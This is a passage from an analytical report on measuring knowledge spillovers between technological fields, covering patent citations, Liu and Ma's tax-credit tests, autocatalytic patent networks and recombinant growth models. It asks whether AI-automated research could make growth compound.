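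The choice of method can change almost completely which patents are counted as AI. In *Measuring artificial intelligence*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of identifying AI patents among US patents from 1990 to 2019. A keyword search found 54,000, and a method from the US patent office found 595,000. Of the 732,000 patents that at least one method identified, only 1.4% were identified by all four. This somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because the overlap can't be larger than the smallest sample, the keyword one, which is about 7% of the total. But only about a fifth of the patents in the keyword sample were identified by all three of the other methods.

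The four methods also produced different trends, with two showing AI patenting slowing in the most recent years and two showing it accelerating. A forecaster who used only one method could find evidence for either trend, depending on which they chose, so a result about AI patents is much more credible if it holds under at least two definitions.

Finally, people use ideas without citing them. Once a method is standard in textbooks, inventors stop naming its source, and a conversation at a conference leaves no record. Citations therefore probably miss more of the influence of old, general ideas, such as basic statistics, than of recent ones. Researchers can ask inventors where their ideas came from, which is slow but works for a sample, or compare the language of the documents.

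### Alternatives to patent citations

Text similarity can reveal links that nobody cited. A program turns each document into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that documents on similar subjects get similar numbers. If papers on lens design begin to resemble slightly older papers on machine learning, lens designers may have borrowed from machine learning. *Classifying patents based on their semantic content* applies the same idea to classification, grouping patents by their text instead of by the patent office's categories.

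In *Oil & Water?*, Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024) used embeddings to study how AI has spread through about 80 million papers in 20 fields. The share of papers that deal with AI rose about thirteenfold between 1985 and 2022. As AI spread through more of a field's journals, the field's AI papers became more similar to AI papers in computer science and less similar to the rest of the field's work. AI ideas had reached these fields without mixing much with their existing work.

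The method has two drawbacks. Similarity doesn't show who borrowed from whom, so the researcher has to guess from dates, and two groups may have started working on the same problem independently. The method is also not fully independent of citations. The program that Duede and colleagues used learned to place papers closer together if one cites the other, so agreement between its results and a citation map is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate sources.

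Joint classification links fields through patents that belong to more than one class. A patent for a camera that removes blur with a neural network, for example, might belong to both an optics class and a computing class. Hötte and colleagues used such combinations to measure how many kinds of technology AI patents involve. The data are available as soon as the patent is, while citations take years to accumulate. Joint classification shows recombination more directly than citations do, but it doesn't show which field supplied the idea.

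Citations from patents to papers show how science feeds into technology, and they capture some of what AI researchers publish but never patent. Hötte and colleagues compared four methods of finding AI patents, one of which used these citations and identified 178,000. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Citations of U.S. academic S&E articles in USPTO utility patents* (2026) breaks such citations down by scientific field, so a forecaster need not always start from the raw records. The table is built as before, but with scientific fields as its columns. It covers only flows from science to technology, so the papers that AI papers cite are a better guide to what reaches AI research from other sciences.

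### What AI research cites

AI researchers mostly cite other computer scientists. The most detailed evidence concerns natural language processing, the field that produced modern language models. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) analysed 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 papers. Computer science received 82% of them, compared with 7.6% for linguistics, 2.8% for mathematics and 2.6% for psychology. In 1990, computer science's share was about 54%.

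Wahle and colleagues measure how varied a field's citations are with a diversity index, which is one minus the sum of the squares of each cited field's share. If two fields received 80% and 20% of the citations, the index would be 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. For language processing, the index fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, so the field now draws on outside work about as little as in this example.

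The pattern is similar in AI more broadly. Gnewuch and Ruas examined about 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences and found that eight of the ten fields the papers cited most were parts of computer science. Those ten fields received over 70% of the citations. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* that early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most.

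It is less clear whether AI research is still becoming more inward-looking. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 conference papers from 2000 to 2024 and concluded that AI has become more open to other disciplines. But their measure of how many disciplines a paper draws on hardly changed. The clearer change was within AI, where computer vision and language processing came to cite machine learning more. Their study also starts ten years after the point when Wahle and colleagues found language processing began to turn inward, so it would miss any narrowing in the 1990s.

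Li and colleagues found that statistics and statistical physics accounted for about 30% of the outside knowledge that machine learning papers cited, and that little went back the other way. The exact share is doubtful because some of the field labels must be wrong. The same analysis gives computational mechanics, which is mostly about simulating solids and fluids, a leading role in research on web search. But the direction is plausible, and it fits with the growing role of mathematics in language processing, where linguistics fell from 60% of citations outside computer science in 2000 to 27% in 2020. A one-way flow like this can help AI, but it doesn't by itself create a feedback loop between the fields.

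These numbers probably understate how much other fields contribute to AI, because some of the most valuable contributions come through products that AI researchers use. A paper about a model trained on ten thousand chips is unlikely to cite research on the lenses used to print them. If the chips became twice as good, the researchers could run more experiments, but their reference lists would look the same. The effect of chip making can instead be estimated from prices and performance, as described earlier for shared inputs.

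Flows from AI to other fields are easier to find but harder to interpret. According to *When AI Meets Science*, papers in other sciences that use AI are more likely to cite computer science than papers that don't. In most fields, both groups cite outside disciplines other than computer science about equally often, so adopting AI doesn't seem to make researchers borrow more widely.

A biologist who cites a paper on neural networks may have used an idea from it to build a new method, which is a knowledge spillover. Or the biologist may only have run the software to sort images, a job an assistant used to do, which is much closer to an automation spillover. The citation looks the same in both cases. Reading a random sample of the citing papers and recording what each one took from AI would give a rough split. If 30 of 100 papers had borrowed an idea and the other 70 had only used a tool, a forecaster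 would count 30% of the citations as knowledge flows and model the rest as extra research labour.

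## Testing whether advances in one field cause advances in another

When patenting rises in one field and later in the fields that cite it, the first field may have helped the others, or something outside all of them may have caused both rises. Smartphone makers, for example, wanted better screens and better batteries and paid for research on both. Patents in the two fields would have risen together even if screen and battery engineers had never read each other's work.

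Economists call an event like this a common shock. Ruling it out matters for forecasts of automated research because AI could speed up one field without any rise in demand for the others. AI agents that speed up screen research will also speed up battery research if screen research helps battery research, but not if the two fields only grew together because people were buying phones.

Checking which field rose first doesn't solve the problem, because shocks often last for years. Suppose demand for phones raises patenting in screens and batteries by 10% for five years. A researcher who compares battery patents with the previous year's screen patents will find that 10% more screen patents go with 10% more battery patents. That looks like a spillover elasticity of 1, although the true value is zero. Acemoglu and colleagues adjusted for long-run averages and for ups and downs common to all fields,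 but those adjustments don't remove a boom that reaches only screens and batteries.

Liu and Ma make the most thorough attempt to deal with common shocks, in the study whose growth model the earlier sections used. Their citation map includes over 36 million patents from more than 40 patent offices, divided into 131 classes, with good coverage from 1976 to 2020. Companies often patent the same invention in several countries, so Liu and Ma count only the first patent in each such family and credit it with the whole family's citations.

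### A few fields supply most of the others

Liu and Ma rank the 131 classes by "innovation centrality". A class scores highly if many patents cite it, especially patents in classes that score highly themselves. If a reader opened a patent, followed one of its citations at random, did the same from the cited patent, and so on, a class's score would be the share of time the reader spent there in the long run. With the previous section's invented citation counts, the reader would spend 39% of the time in chip making, 33% in optics and 28% in AI software.

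In the real data, medical and veterinary science ranks first, followed by computing and then basic electrical components, a class that includes semiconductors. Communications, measuring and testing, vehicles, and optics come next. The top class scores about twice as high as the fifth, ten times as high as the 20th and 30 times as high as the 50th.

The flows are also very uneven. Nearly all classes cite the central ones heavily, but the central classes cite the rest very little. An advance in computing can therefore help furniture makers, but furniture makers contribute almost nothing to computing. A self-reinforcing loop would have to run mainly among the central classes. Computing, semiconductors and optics all rank in the top seven, which gives some support to the idea of a loop through AI, chips and optics. But a high rank reflects influence on all fields together, so medical science's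 top rank is no reason to expect medicine to speed up AI.

A field could also rank highly just because a country spends heavily on it, which produces more patents for others to cite. To check this for the United States, Liu and Ma rebuilt the network using only Japanese patents that cite other Japanese patents, and their findings held. That makes American spending an unlikely explanation, though Japan may have favoured the same fields. The order of the classes is more reliable than the exact scores. When Liu and Ma used total citations between classes instead of shares, the new scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.52, but the rankings correlated at 0.93.

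In the study's growth model, long-run growth is fastest when a country divides its researchers in proportion to these scores. The best division for consumers also depends on what they buy today. By that standard, the United States spent only about 55% of the recommended amount on semiconductor research, and moving to the recommended division would be worth about 8% more consumption every year. A company with automated researchers could move them between fields far more easily than a country can retrain people. But moving researchers would bring the predicted gain only if the citations reflect fields helping each other.

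### Three ways to deal with common shocks

Liu and Ma tested this in the United States by switching from patent classes to 95 industries, because data on research spending are easier to match to industries. For each industry and year, they combined the patents that other industries had filed over the previous ten years, giving more weight to the industries it cited more. They then checked whether an industry filed more patents when this upstream measure was higher, after allowing for its own research spending, its long-run average and fluctuations common to all industries. The coefficient on the upstream measure was 0.555. It is not straightforward to interpret as a percentage, but its positive sign means that industries tended to file more patents when the industries they cite had been filing more.

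To check for common shocks, Liu and Ma first compared upstream with downstream industries, as Acemoglu and colleagues had done with patent classes. They added a second measure based on downstream industries' patents. Its coefficient was −0.112, with a 95% range from −0.41 to 0.19, while the upstream coefficient barely changed, at 0.605. That range is too wide to support their description of the downstream effect as "precisely zero", but the contrast with the upstream effect is clear.

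A shock to both fields could still produce a positive result on this test if it reached the upstream field first. For example, a government might fund materials research and, five years later, fund batteries that use those materials. Patents on materials would then predict patents on batteries, but not the reverse, even if the battery engineers had learned nothing from the materials research.

Fields can also grow together because companies in one buy from companies in the other. When car sales rise, car makers order more batteries, and battery companies can afford more research. To check for this, Liu and Ma built another version of the upstream measure that weights each industry by how much it supplies instead of how often it is cited. The two kinds of link have a correlation of only 0.32 in the United States, so they are different enough to compare. With both measures included, the coefficient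 was 0.509 for citation links and 0.258 for supply links.

This is good evidence that supply links don't account for the effect of citations, but weaker evidence that supply links don't matter. The 95% range for the supply-link coefficient runs from −0.07 to 0.58. In the July 2023 draft, where Liu and Ma measured research spending differently, the coefficient was 0.363 and distinguishable from zero.

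The strongest test uses something that changes the amount of research in one field and affects the other field only through that research. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013) used taxes in this way in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*. American states offer different tax credits for research and change them at different times, so research sometimes gets cheaper for some firms and not for others. They used these changes, along with federal ones, to separate the benefit a firm gets from other firms' research on similar technology from the harm it suffers when its competitors improve their products. The benefit was larger, and the total return to society from a firm's research was at least twice the return to the firm. This shows that research helps other firms, but those firms may be in the same field.

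Liu and Ma applied the method to industries. They first calculated how state taxes changed the cost of research in each industry, based on where its research takes place. For example, if 60% of an industry's inventors work in a state that cuts research costs by 5%, and the rest work in states that change nothing, the industry's costs fall by 3%. They used these costs to predict each industry's patents, then built a predicted version of the upstream measure from those patents. They used the predicted version to isolate the part of the actual upstream measure that moved with taxes, and checked whether downstream patenting moved with that part.

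The coefficient was 0.583, close to the original 0.555. It should have been much lower if common shocks had caused most of the original estimate. But the 95% range runs from 0.06 to 1.11, so the test is much better evidence that spillovers exist than of how large they are.

The tax method has weaknesses too. Software and chip companies both cluster in California, so a Californian tax credit makes research cheaper in both industries at once. Controlling for each industry's own research spending should remove much of this problem, though perhaps not all of it. More worryingly, a 1% fall in an industry's research costs went with about 12% more patents, an increase too large for the tax savings alone to explain. Industries concentrated in states with generous credits may have been growing for other reasons, some of which could also have helped neighbouring industries.

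### Weaker results worldwide

Liu and Ma repeated the tests on 570 combinations of country and industry, such as German car making or Korean electronics. The pattern was the same, but the coefficients were smaller. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Coefficient | United States | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream patents | 0.555 (0.21 to 0.90) | 0.162 (0.05 to 0.27) |
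| Upstream patents, using taxes | 0.583 (0.06 to 1.11) | 0.226 (0.00 to 0.45) |
| Downstream patents | −0.112 (−0.41 to 0.19) | −0.059 (−0.14 to 0.02) |
| Patents of suppliers | 0.258 (−0.07 to 0.58) | 0.070 (−0.06 to 0.20) |

Liu and Ma suggest that ideas spread more slowly across borders because of differences in language and culture, and because some technology doesn't suit local conditions. Part of the difference may also come from the test itself. The worldwide version removes anything that affects the same industry in every country in a given year. This protects well against worldwide booms, but it also removes real spillovers that happen everywhere at once, such as better chips helping car makers in every country.

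The worldwide measure also includes the same industry in other countries, so it would count German car makers learning from Japanese ones, even though both are in the same field. The worldwide coefficient therefore mixes spillovers between fields with speedups within a field, and the US figure is a better guide for forecasters interested in spillovers between fields.

The worldwide result also depends on how finely the study divides technology. With several hundred detailed patent classes instead of industries, the upstream coefficient falls from 0.162 to 0.05. In the United States, the same change makes little difference to the upstream coefficient, which is 0.519, but it makes the downstream coefficient clearly negative, at −0.243. It is hard to see why progress in downstream fields would hold back the fields that supply them. Upstream and downstream patenting may move together so closely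 that the regression cannot separate their effects well, in which case it could be overstating the upstream effect.

For US industries, the upstream coefficient is higher when the outcome is the number of citations the new patents later receive, at 0.790, or 0.917 with the tax method. Industries with productive upstream neighbours seem to file more patents and better ones. This makes it less likely that the main result comes from companies filing more patents on the same amount of progress.

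### How to read the coefficient

The June 2024 draft reports the US result with two different sets of numbers. The text gives 0.586 for upstream patents and 0.275 for the industry's own research spending, while the table gives 0.555 and 0.426. The numbers in the text match the table in the July 2023 draft, in which Liu and Ma used 94 industries and measured research by the previous year's spending. The later draft uses 95 industries and adds up spending over five years, with older spending counting for less. Liu and Ma appear to have updated the table but not the sentence describing it, so 0.555 is the figure to use.

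Versions of a paper can differ much more than this. According to the abstract of the version that Liu and Ma released through the National Bureau of Economic Research, the United States could gain more than 19.6% by dividing its research as efficiently as Japan does. The conclusion of the June 2024 draft puts the same gain at 8%.

A harder problem is that 0.555 may not be a plain elasticity (the percentage rise in an industry's patents for each 1% rise in upstream patenting). As printed, the formula for the upstream measure takes the logarithm of each industry's patents in each of the past ten years, weights it by citation share and adds up the results. This sum is ten times as sensitive as an average over the ten years would be.

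Suppose 60% of an industry's citations are to its own patents and 40% are to other industries' patents, and that all the other industries file 1% more patents every year for ten years. If the measure is an average over the ten years, it rises by 0.4%, and the industry then files about 0.22% more patents (0.555 × 0.4%). If the measure is a sum, the effect is ten times as large.

| Reading of the coefficient | Extra patents from 1% more patenting in all other industries |
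|---|---|
| Measure is an average over ten years | 0.22% |
| Coefficient is a plain elasticity | 0.56% |
| Measure is a sum over ten years, as printed | 2.2% |

The choice between an average and a sum could determine whether a model predicts explosive growth. If the number of patents tracks progress and β = 1 in every field, the spectral radius of the spillover table would be about 0.22 with an average, far below the threshold for explosive growth, and about 2.2 with a sum, far above it.

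The average is much more likely to be right. In the equation from which Liu and Ma derive the test, the weights on past years add up to one, as they do in an average. The results for other time windows also suggest an average. An industry that files many patents in one year usually files many in the next, so differences between industries would be roughly twice as large in a sum over 20 years as in a sum over ten, and the coefficient should be about half as large. In the earlier sample, the coefficient instead rose with the length of the window, from 0.454 for five years to 0.586 for ten and 0.697 for 20. One might expect this from an average, since a longer window smooths out more of the noise.

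A reasonable estimate for the United States is therefore that 1% more patenting in all other industries leads to about 0.2% more in the industry that learns from them. The ranges in the table above give 0.08% to 0.36%, or 0.02% to 0.44% with the tax method. The assumed 40% is realistic because it falls within the range that Acemoglu and colleagues found for citations to other detailed classes.

This interpretation of the coefficient also lets us check the growth model, which assumes that the exponents on all fields' knowledge add up to one. If they do, the coefficient should be about 1. The estimate is 0.555, which suggests that spillovers are a little over half as strong as the model assumes. Citations are a noisy record of learning, which probably pushes the estimate down, and the range from the tax method includes 1. Even so, the estimated gains from moving researchers towards the central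 fields could be too high.

### How long a spillover lasts

Liu and Ma also estimated how the effect of upstream patents changes as they age. They found that the effect halves about every four years, or decays at a rate of 0.17 a year. If an unusually good year in optics at first raised patenting in chip making by 2%, the effect would be about 1% after four years and 0.5% after eight.

The effect of a lasting improvement, by contrast, grows over time, because each year's new ideas add to what remains of the effect of earlier ones. If optics permanently became more productive, chip making would get about half of the full benefit within four years, three quarters within eight and 82% within ten.

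In the model, chip makers start to benefit straight away, and the four-year half-life describes how quickly the benefit of any one year's patents fades. The figure is an average across industries staffed by people. Automated researchers might absorb ideas from other fields much faster, so a forecast shouldn't treat the half-life as fixed.

### Testing spillovers by prediction

Another test is to hide the later part of the data and see whether information about related technologies helps to predict a technology's later rate of innovation. Anton Pichler, François Lafond and J. Doyne Farmer (2020) did this in *Technological Interdependencies Predict Innovation Dynamics*, using US patents from 1836 to 2017. In their model, the rate of innovation in a technology depends on the rates in the technologies it builds on. They compared its predictions with those of simpler models that used only the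 technology's own history.

Including neighbouring fields improved predictions by 28% on average when the model was given those fields' future growth rates, and by 20% when it wasn't. The 20% figure is the relevant one for forecasters, because they don't have future patent data.

The main strength of this test is that it guards against a model that fits the past by accident. With enough fields and possible links, a researcher can always find some pattern in old data, but an accidental pattern is unlikely to improve predictions for years the researcher left out. The test also uses nearly two centuries of patents, so one episode, such as the growth of the internet, is less likely to explain the result.

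But a common shock can improve predictions just as well as a spillover can. If governments usually fund battery research two years before they fund research on electric motors, a rise in battery patents will predict a rise in motor patents for as long as governments keep doing this. Now suppose AI agents double the pace of battery research while funding for motors stays the same. A model based on the past pattern would predict a boom in motor patents, even though there would be no reason to expect one.

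Automated research would speed up some fields for reasons that have little to do with why they grew in the past, so the tax results are more relevant to takeoff speed than the prediction results. However, the tax results cover a much shorter period and have a large margin of error.

### A checklist for estimates of spillover strength

A forecaster who finds a new estimate can put these questions to it before using it in a growth model:

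- Why did research in the upstream field change? A tax change, a court ruling or a grant awarded by lottery is a good answer. If the only answer is that the field was growing, a common shock could account for the whole estimate, and the forecaster should include zero in the range.
- Did the researchers test the opposite direction, and how wide was the margin of error? A downstream effect that is "not significant" could still be half as large as the upstream one.
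- What happens to the receiving field if every upstream field rises by 1%? Working this out from the formula, with realistic citation shares, catches most mistakes about units. A result above 1% would be surprising and deserves a second look.
- Does "upstream" include the same field in other companies or countries? If so, the estimate covers more than spillovers between fields.
- Is the effect immediate or long-run? The growth model needs φ, the immediate effect, to calculate s. Studies that leave out the receiving field's own past progress, as the main regression in Liu and Ma does, produce something between the two. Adding the field's own past patents in the earlier sample gave a coefficient of 0.742 instead of 0.586.
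- What did the study count? Patents are only a stand-in for progress. An estimate based on performance, such as computation per dollar, is worth more even if it covers fewer fields.
- Does the estimate hold with narrower fields? The worldwide coefficient that fell from 0.162 to 0.05 would have looked quite solid to someone who saw only the first number.
- Do the text and the tables agree, and is there a newer draft? If the numbers differ, the one to use is the one whose sample and method match the current description.

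## Checking whether spillovers between fields have compounded

The tax results suggest that advances in one field cause advances in others. For spillovers to compound, the fields also have to form a loop, so that a field's advances eventually lead to further advances in that same field.

The arrangement of the spillovers matters as well as their size. Suppose the long-run spillovers (s) between computing and materials science add up to 0.9. They could be even, at 0.45 each way, or lopsided, at 0.8 from computing to materials science and 0.1 in the other direction. With two fields, the spectral radius is the square root of the product of the two spillovers, because a round trip takes two steps. The growth rates below assume that each field's own research contributes 2% a year.

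| | 0.45 each way | 0.8 out, 0.1 back |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| What computing gets back from a 10% advance of its own | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Growth of computing per year | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| Growth of materials science per year | 3.6% | 3.9% |

The loop is much weaker in the lopsided case, even though materials science grows faster and owes more of its growth to computing. The spillover back to computing is only 0.1, so the spillover from computing to materials science would have to exceed 10 before growth exploded. Someone who studied only materials science would miss this and think spillovers mattered more there.

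### Computing gives more than it gets

Computing looks more like the lopsided case. It is one of the central fields in Liu and Ma's ranking. Nearly all the other fields cite the central ones heavily, and most get very few citations back.

Suppose computing has a spillover of 0.5 to each of ten other fields and gets 0.02 back from each, and the ten don't help one another. The spillovers from computing add up to 5, but they aren't explosive because so little comes back. If computing advances by 10%, each of the other fields gains 5% and gives back 0.1%, so computing gains only 1%. The spectral radius is 0.32.

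If one of the ten fields is chip making, and it gives back 0.3 instead of 0.02, the spectral radius rises to 0.49. Chip making then returns 1.5% to computing, compared with 0.9% from the other nine fields combined. A forecaster judging whether AI research will speed itself up through other fields should therefore focus on the few fields that supply it rather than the many that use it.

These examples cover only the ideas that fields give each other. Automation spillovers could strengthen the loop further.

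### Why citation shares can't settle the question

The largest eigenvalue of a table of citation shares can't show whether spillovers compound, because it is always one. If knowledge in every field rises by 1%, the table gives each field a weighted average of those gains, which is 1% whatever the shares are.

In the example with computing and materials science, the shares don't show whether the spillovers are even or lopsided, which is the difference that matters. If the table leaves out citations within a field, all of each field's citations go to the other, so both rows show 100% in either case. Including citations within each field may reveal some of the difference, but the largest eigenvalue is still one.

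The rows also add up to one in Liu and Ma's main growth model, so growth is steady when the number of scientists is fixed. With the decay rate of 0.17 a year from the previous section, the growth rate would instead double about every 41 years if every row added up to 1.1, and halve about every 41 years if every row added up to 0.9. A more general version of the model lets the strength of each link change as knowledge builds up, but its rows still add up to one. Because Liu and Ma assume this from the start, the steady growth in their model isn't evidence that spillovers don't compound.

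A better method is to multiply each row of shares by an estimate of how strongly that field responds to outside knowledge. The previous section's estimate for US industries gave a spectral radius of about 0.2, but that estimate is an average across industries. An average of 0.45 would fit the even and lopsided cases equally well, so a forecaster also needs a separate estimate for computing.

### Loops between patent classes

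Another approach is to look for the loops themselves, as *Technology networks* (Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues, 2018) did for 121 patent classes from 1980 to 2011, using patents from about 500,000 firms in over 3,000 regions. It drew a link from one class to another if regions that specialised in the first often went on to specialise in the second, so it didn't rely on citations. To exclude coincidences, it compared the links with those in 1,000 random networks that had, on average, the same number of specialities per region and regions per class.

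They then searched for an "autocatalytic set", a group of classes in which each gets help from at least one other member. Its core consists of classes connected by closed loops, and its periphery consists of classes that benefit from the core but give nothing back to it. A field that used AI but contributed nothing to AI research would be in the periphery.

In the early 1980s, the set consisted almost entirely of chemistry and metallurgy and contained about 10% of patents. By 2010, it covered about half of all classes, and most of those were in the core. In the later years, every class in the electricity section was in the core, while textiles and paper stayed outside for almost the whole period. Links between broad areas of technology were about as common as links within them.

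Classes in the set also averaged more patents than classes outside it, about twice as many at first and about ten times as many by 2011. The tenfold gap may be unusual, though. Napolitano and colleagues also report that in the last decade of the data, the set held almost 80% of patents with just over half of the classes, or about four times as many patents per class as outside the set.

Even a fourfold gap doesn't show that loops made these classes grow, because membership of the set changed. Suppose the set contains four classes with 200 patents each. Outside it, four classes have 160 each and four have 40 each, so the outside average is 100 and the gap is twofold. If the four larger outside classes join the set, its average becomes 180 and the outside average falls to 40. The gap is then 4.5-fold, although no class has gained any patents. Tracking the same classes before and after they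 joined would be a better test.

The links also may not show that one field helped another. A region's chemical companies might move into medicines because they already have the laboratories and customers, or a new university might build up one department after another. The method also misses ideas that travel between regions, which citations can capture.

Napolitano and colleagues also calculate the largest eigenvalue of their network, which rose over the period. This eigenvalue can't be compared with the threshold for explosive growth, because their network counts every link as 1, however weak, so any closed loop makes the eigenvalue at least 1. If three fields were linked in a circle with a true strength of 0.1 per link, the largest eigenvalue would be 1 in their network but 0.1 using the true strengths. Their growth equation also has no diminishing returns, so any loop produces exponential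 growth. The study is reasonable evidence that loops exist and cross the boundaries between broad fields, but it doesn't measure how strong they are.

### Theory and practice before 1800

The economic historian Joel Mokyr made the best-known claim that spillovers once changed the course of growth. He argued in 2002 that waves of invention used to die out because theoretical and practical knowledge contributed little to each other, and that growth became self-sustaining after the two began to reinforce each other in the eighteenth century. For example, waterwheel engineers such as John Smeaton started from unsettled questions in physics and tested them with models and measurements, and their results improved the theory of moving water. The new wheels captured 60% to 80% of the water's energy, up from 30% to 40% for traditional designs.

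*Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick, 2026) tested the claim with about 286,000 titles printed between 1600 and 1800 and short descriptions of patents. English titles of the time averaged about 55 words and worked much like abstracts. About 6,300 of the works were theoretical, in subjects such as physics, astronomy and mathematics, and about 4,800 were practical, in subjects such as navigation, instruments and trades.

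Koschnick used a language model trained mostly on historical texts to measure how similar titles were. A title counted as innovative if it was closer to what its field published over the next 20 years than to what the field had published before. It counted as borrowing from the other kind of knowledge if it was closer to that kind's recent titles than similar earlier works in its own field had been. Koschnick then checked whether titles that borrowed more were more innovative than others from the same subject and year.

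Before 1720, practical works that borrowed more from theory were less innovative. Some of the theory was wrong, and some of the inventions made no economic sense, such as a burning glass for melting metal. Theoretical works that borrowed more from practice were not detectably more innovative until 1740. In both 1740–1759 and 1760–1779, works of either kind that borrowed more from the other were more innovative. In 1760–1779, twice as much borrowing was associated with 10.6% more innovation in practical works and 8.3% more in theoretical ones.

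Changes in writing style could create a similar pattern, but Koschnick's checks make that explanation less likely. Rewriting every title in a simple style left the main results unchanged. When Koschnick replaced the theoretical or practical works with each of the other subjects in the catalogue, such as poetry and law, none had as large an effect in 1760–1779.

A harder problem is that some authors were more capable than others. Fellows of the Royal Society and authors with a university education borrowed more from other fields, and they might have written innovative books without borrowing. Koschnick describes the results as associations, not as causal effects. The measures are also noisy. The correlation between a patent's innovation score and the historical citations it received was only 0.02 for 1720–1799. Among patents, Koschnick found no significant effect in textiles, one of the main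 industries of the Industrial Revolution.

"Positive feedback" is also a weaker condition here than compounding. It requires only that both effects are above zero, while explosive growth requires a round trip to return more than the original gain. The two percentages correspond to elasticities of about 0.15 and 0.11. These describe similarity between texts, so they can't be used directly in the growth equation. But if they were spillover elasticities, and β = 1, a round trip would return less than 2% of the original gain. Even if noise has made the estimates several times too small, the loop would be far below the threshold for explosive growth. The study supports Mokyr's view that the two kinds of knowledge began to help each other before growth took off, but doesn't show that the loop was strong enough to cause the takeoff.

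### Why countless combinations haven't made growth accelerate

There is also a theoretical reason to expect compounding. Every new idea can combine with all the existing ones, so the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) builds a growth model on this observation. Its example is Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials in his light bulb before one worked. The bulb then became part of other inventions, such as desk lamps and headlights.

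*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article about this kind of model, gives a numerical example. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of those pairs work, they produce 49 new ideas, and the resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 untried pairs. Growth looks ordinary for a few rounds, but there are about 1.6 million untried pairs in the sixth round and 153 million in the seventh.

But someone has to test each pair. If a test costs $1 million, the entire output of the United States in 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests a year. That would cover all of 1.6 million pairs but only 14% of 153 million. Once there are more pairs than anyone can afford to test, adding more makes no difference. Growth then settles at a steady rate, because each successful idea brings in income that pays for a certain number of further tests. In Weitzman's account, growth is ultimately limited by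 the capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones, rather than by the number of possible ideas.

The steady rate depends on tests staying equally productive. If combining ideas gets harder, growth can stop, and if it gets easier, growth can explode.

Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, gives a different explanation, that very good combinations are extremely rare. He compares ideas to ingredients and combinations to recipes. Each ingredient can be in a recipe or not, so 100 ingredients make 2¹⁰⁰ recipes, or about 10³⁰. In his model, each recipe's productivity is a random draw from a probability distribution, and people use only the best recipe they have found.

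In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution (the bell curve), extreme values are very rare. With a standard normal distribution, it takes about two tries on average to find a recipe with a productivity above 0, six to find one above 1, and over 3 million to find one above 5. The number of recipes grows exponentially as ingredients are added, but beating the current best also gets much harder, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Going from 100 to 200 ingredients raises the number of recipes from about 10³⁰ to about 10⁶⁰, but with a normal distribution the best recipe improves by only about 41%.

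The result depends on the shape of the tail. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, the productivity of the best recipe grows as follows in the long run:

| Distribution of productivity | Growth of the best recipe |
|---|---|
| Gompertz (extremely thin tail) | Falls towards zero |
| Normal | 1% a year |
| Exponential | 2% a year |
| Lognormal (somewhat thicker tail) | Keeps accelerating |

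Combination can therefore produce accelerating growth in this model, but not with the most familiar thin-tailed distributions. As evidence for thin tails, Jones cites the substantial rise in the yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers. With thin tails, each improvement is small, so steady growth needs more and more of them. An older model by Samuel Kortum, with a thicker tail, predicts a constant number of valuable ideas a year. The rising counts fit thin tails better, although changes in patent law or in how universities reward researchers can also raise them.

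The model also suggests that pooling ideas from different fields raises growth only temporarily. If two fields with 100 ingredients each begin to share them, and the quality of recipes is normally distributed, the best recipe in each field eventually gets 41% better. After that, growth again depends on how fast researchers add ingredients, which in the model depends on how fast the number of researchers grows.

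The explanations conflict on whether testing recipes is costly. In Jones's model, researchers who add an ingredient learn how good all the new recipes are, even though each ingredient doubles the number of recipes. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes this as sorting the combinations for free and then working only on the promising ones. If every recipe needed a costly test, as in Weitzman's model, and the number of tests grew exponentially, thin tails would make growth slow down, so the two limits together are harsher than either alone.

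There is some historical support for a combinatorial explosion. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) argue that the Industrial Revolution was one. In their model, people combine and modify existing goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and a long period of slow change is certain to end in a sudden takeoff. The model fits that historical pattern, but so do many others, and growth in output per person has been remarkably steady for the last hundred years. Koschnick's results also suggest that the way people combined things did change, because borrowing from theory went from harmful to helpful within a few decades. An optimist could reply that one explosion shows another is possible if something removes the present limit.

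### Whether cheap AI research would lift these limits

Automated research could greatly expand the capacity to test ideas, which is what limits growth in Weitzman's model. Suppose it cuts the cost of a test from $1 million to $1,000. The United States could then afford 21 billion tests a year, easily enough for the 153 million pairs. But if 1% of those worked, the next round would have about 1.2 trillion untried pairs, and the country could test less than 2% of them in a year. A thousandfold fall in cost would therefore allow one more round of explosive growth. Growth would then settle at a much higher steady rate, because the income from each idea would pay for more tests. It would keep accelerating only if tests kept getting cheaper relative to income.

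AI may not reduce the work involved in some parts of a test. It could have suggested filaments to Edison, but someone would still have had to make them and see how long they burned. Clancy explains why this matters in *What if we could automate invention?*, using a simplified version of a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In this version, each advance needs twice as much research as the last, and the number of human researchers doubles every century, so each advance takes a century.

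If robots do all the research, and each advance makes it possible to build ten times as many robots, the next advances take 20 years, then four, then less than one. But if people still have to do some essential tasks, and robots take over 2.3% of those each year, the people freed from automated tasks move to the remaining ones, and each advance takes about 23 years. That is much less than a century, but progress never accelerates. This result depends on the remaining tasks being essential. If better data analysis could replace most experiments, partial automation would have nearly the same effect as full automation.

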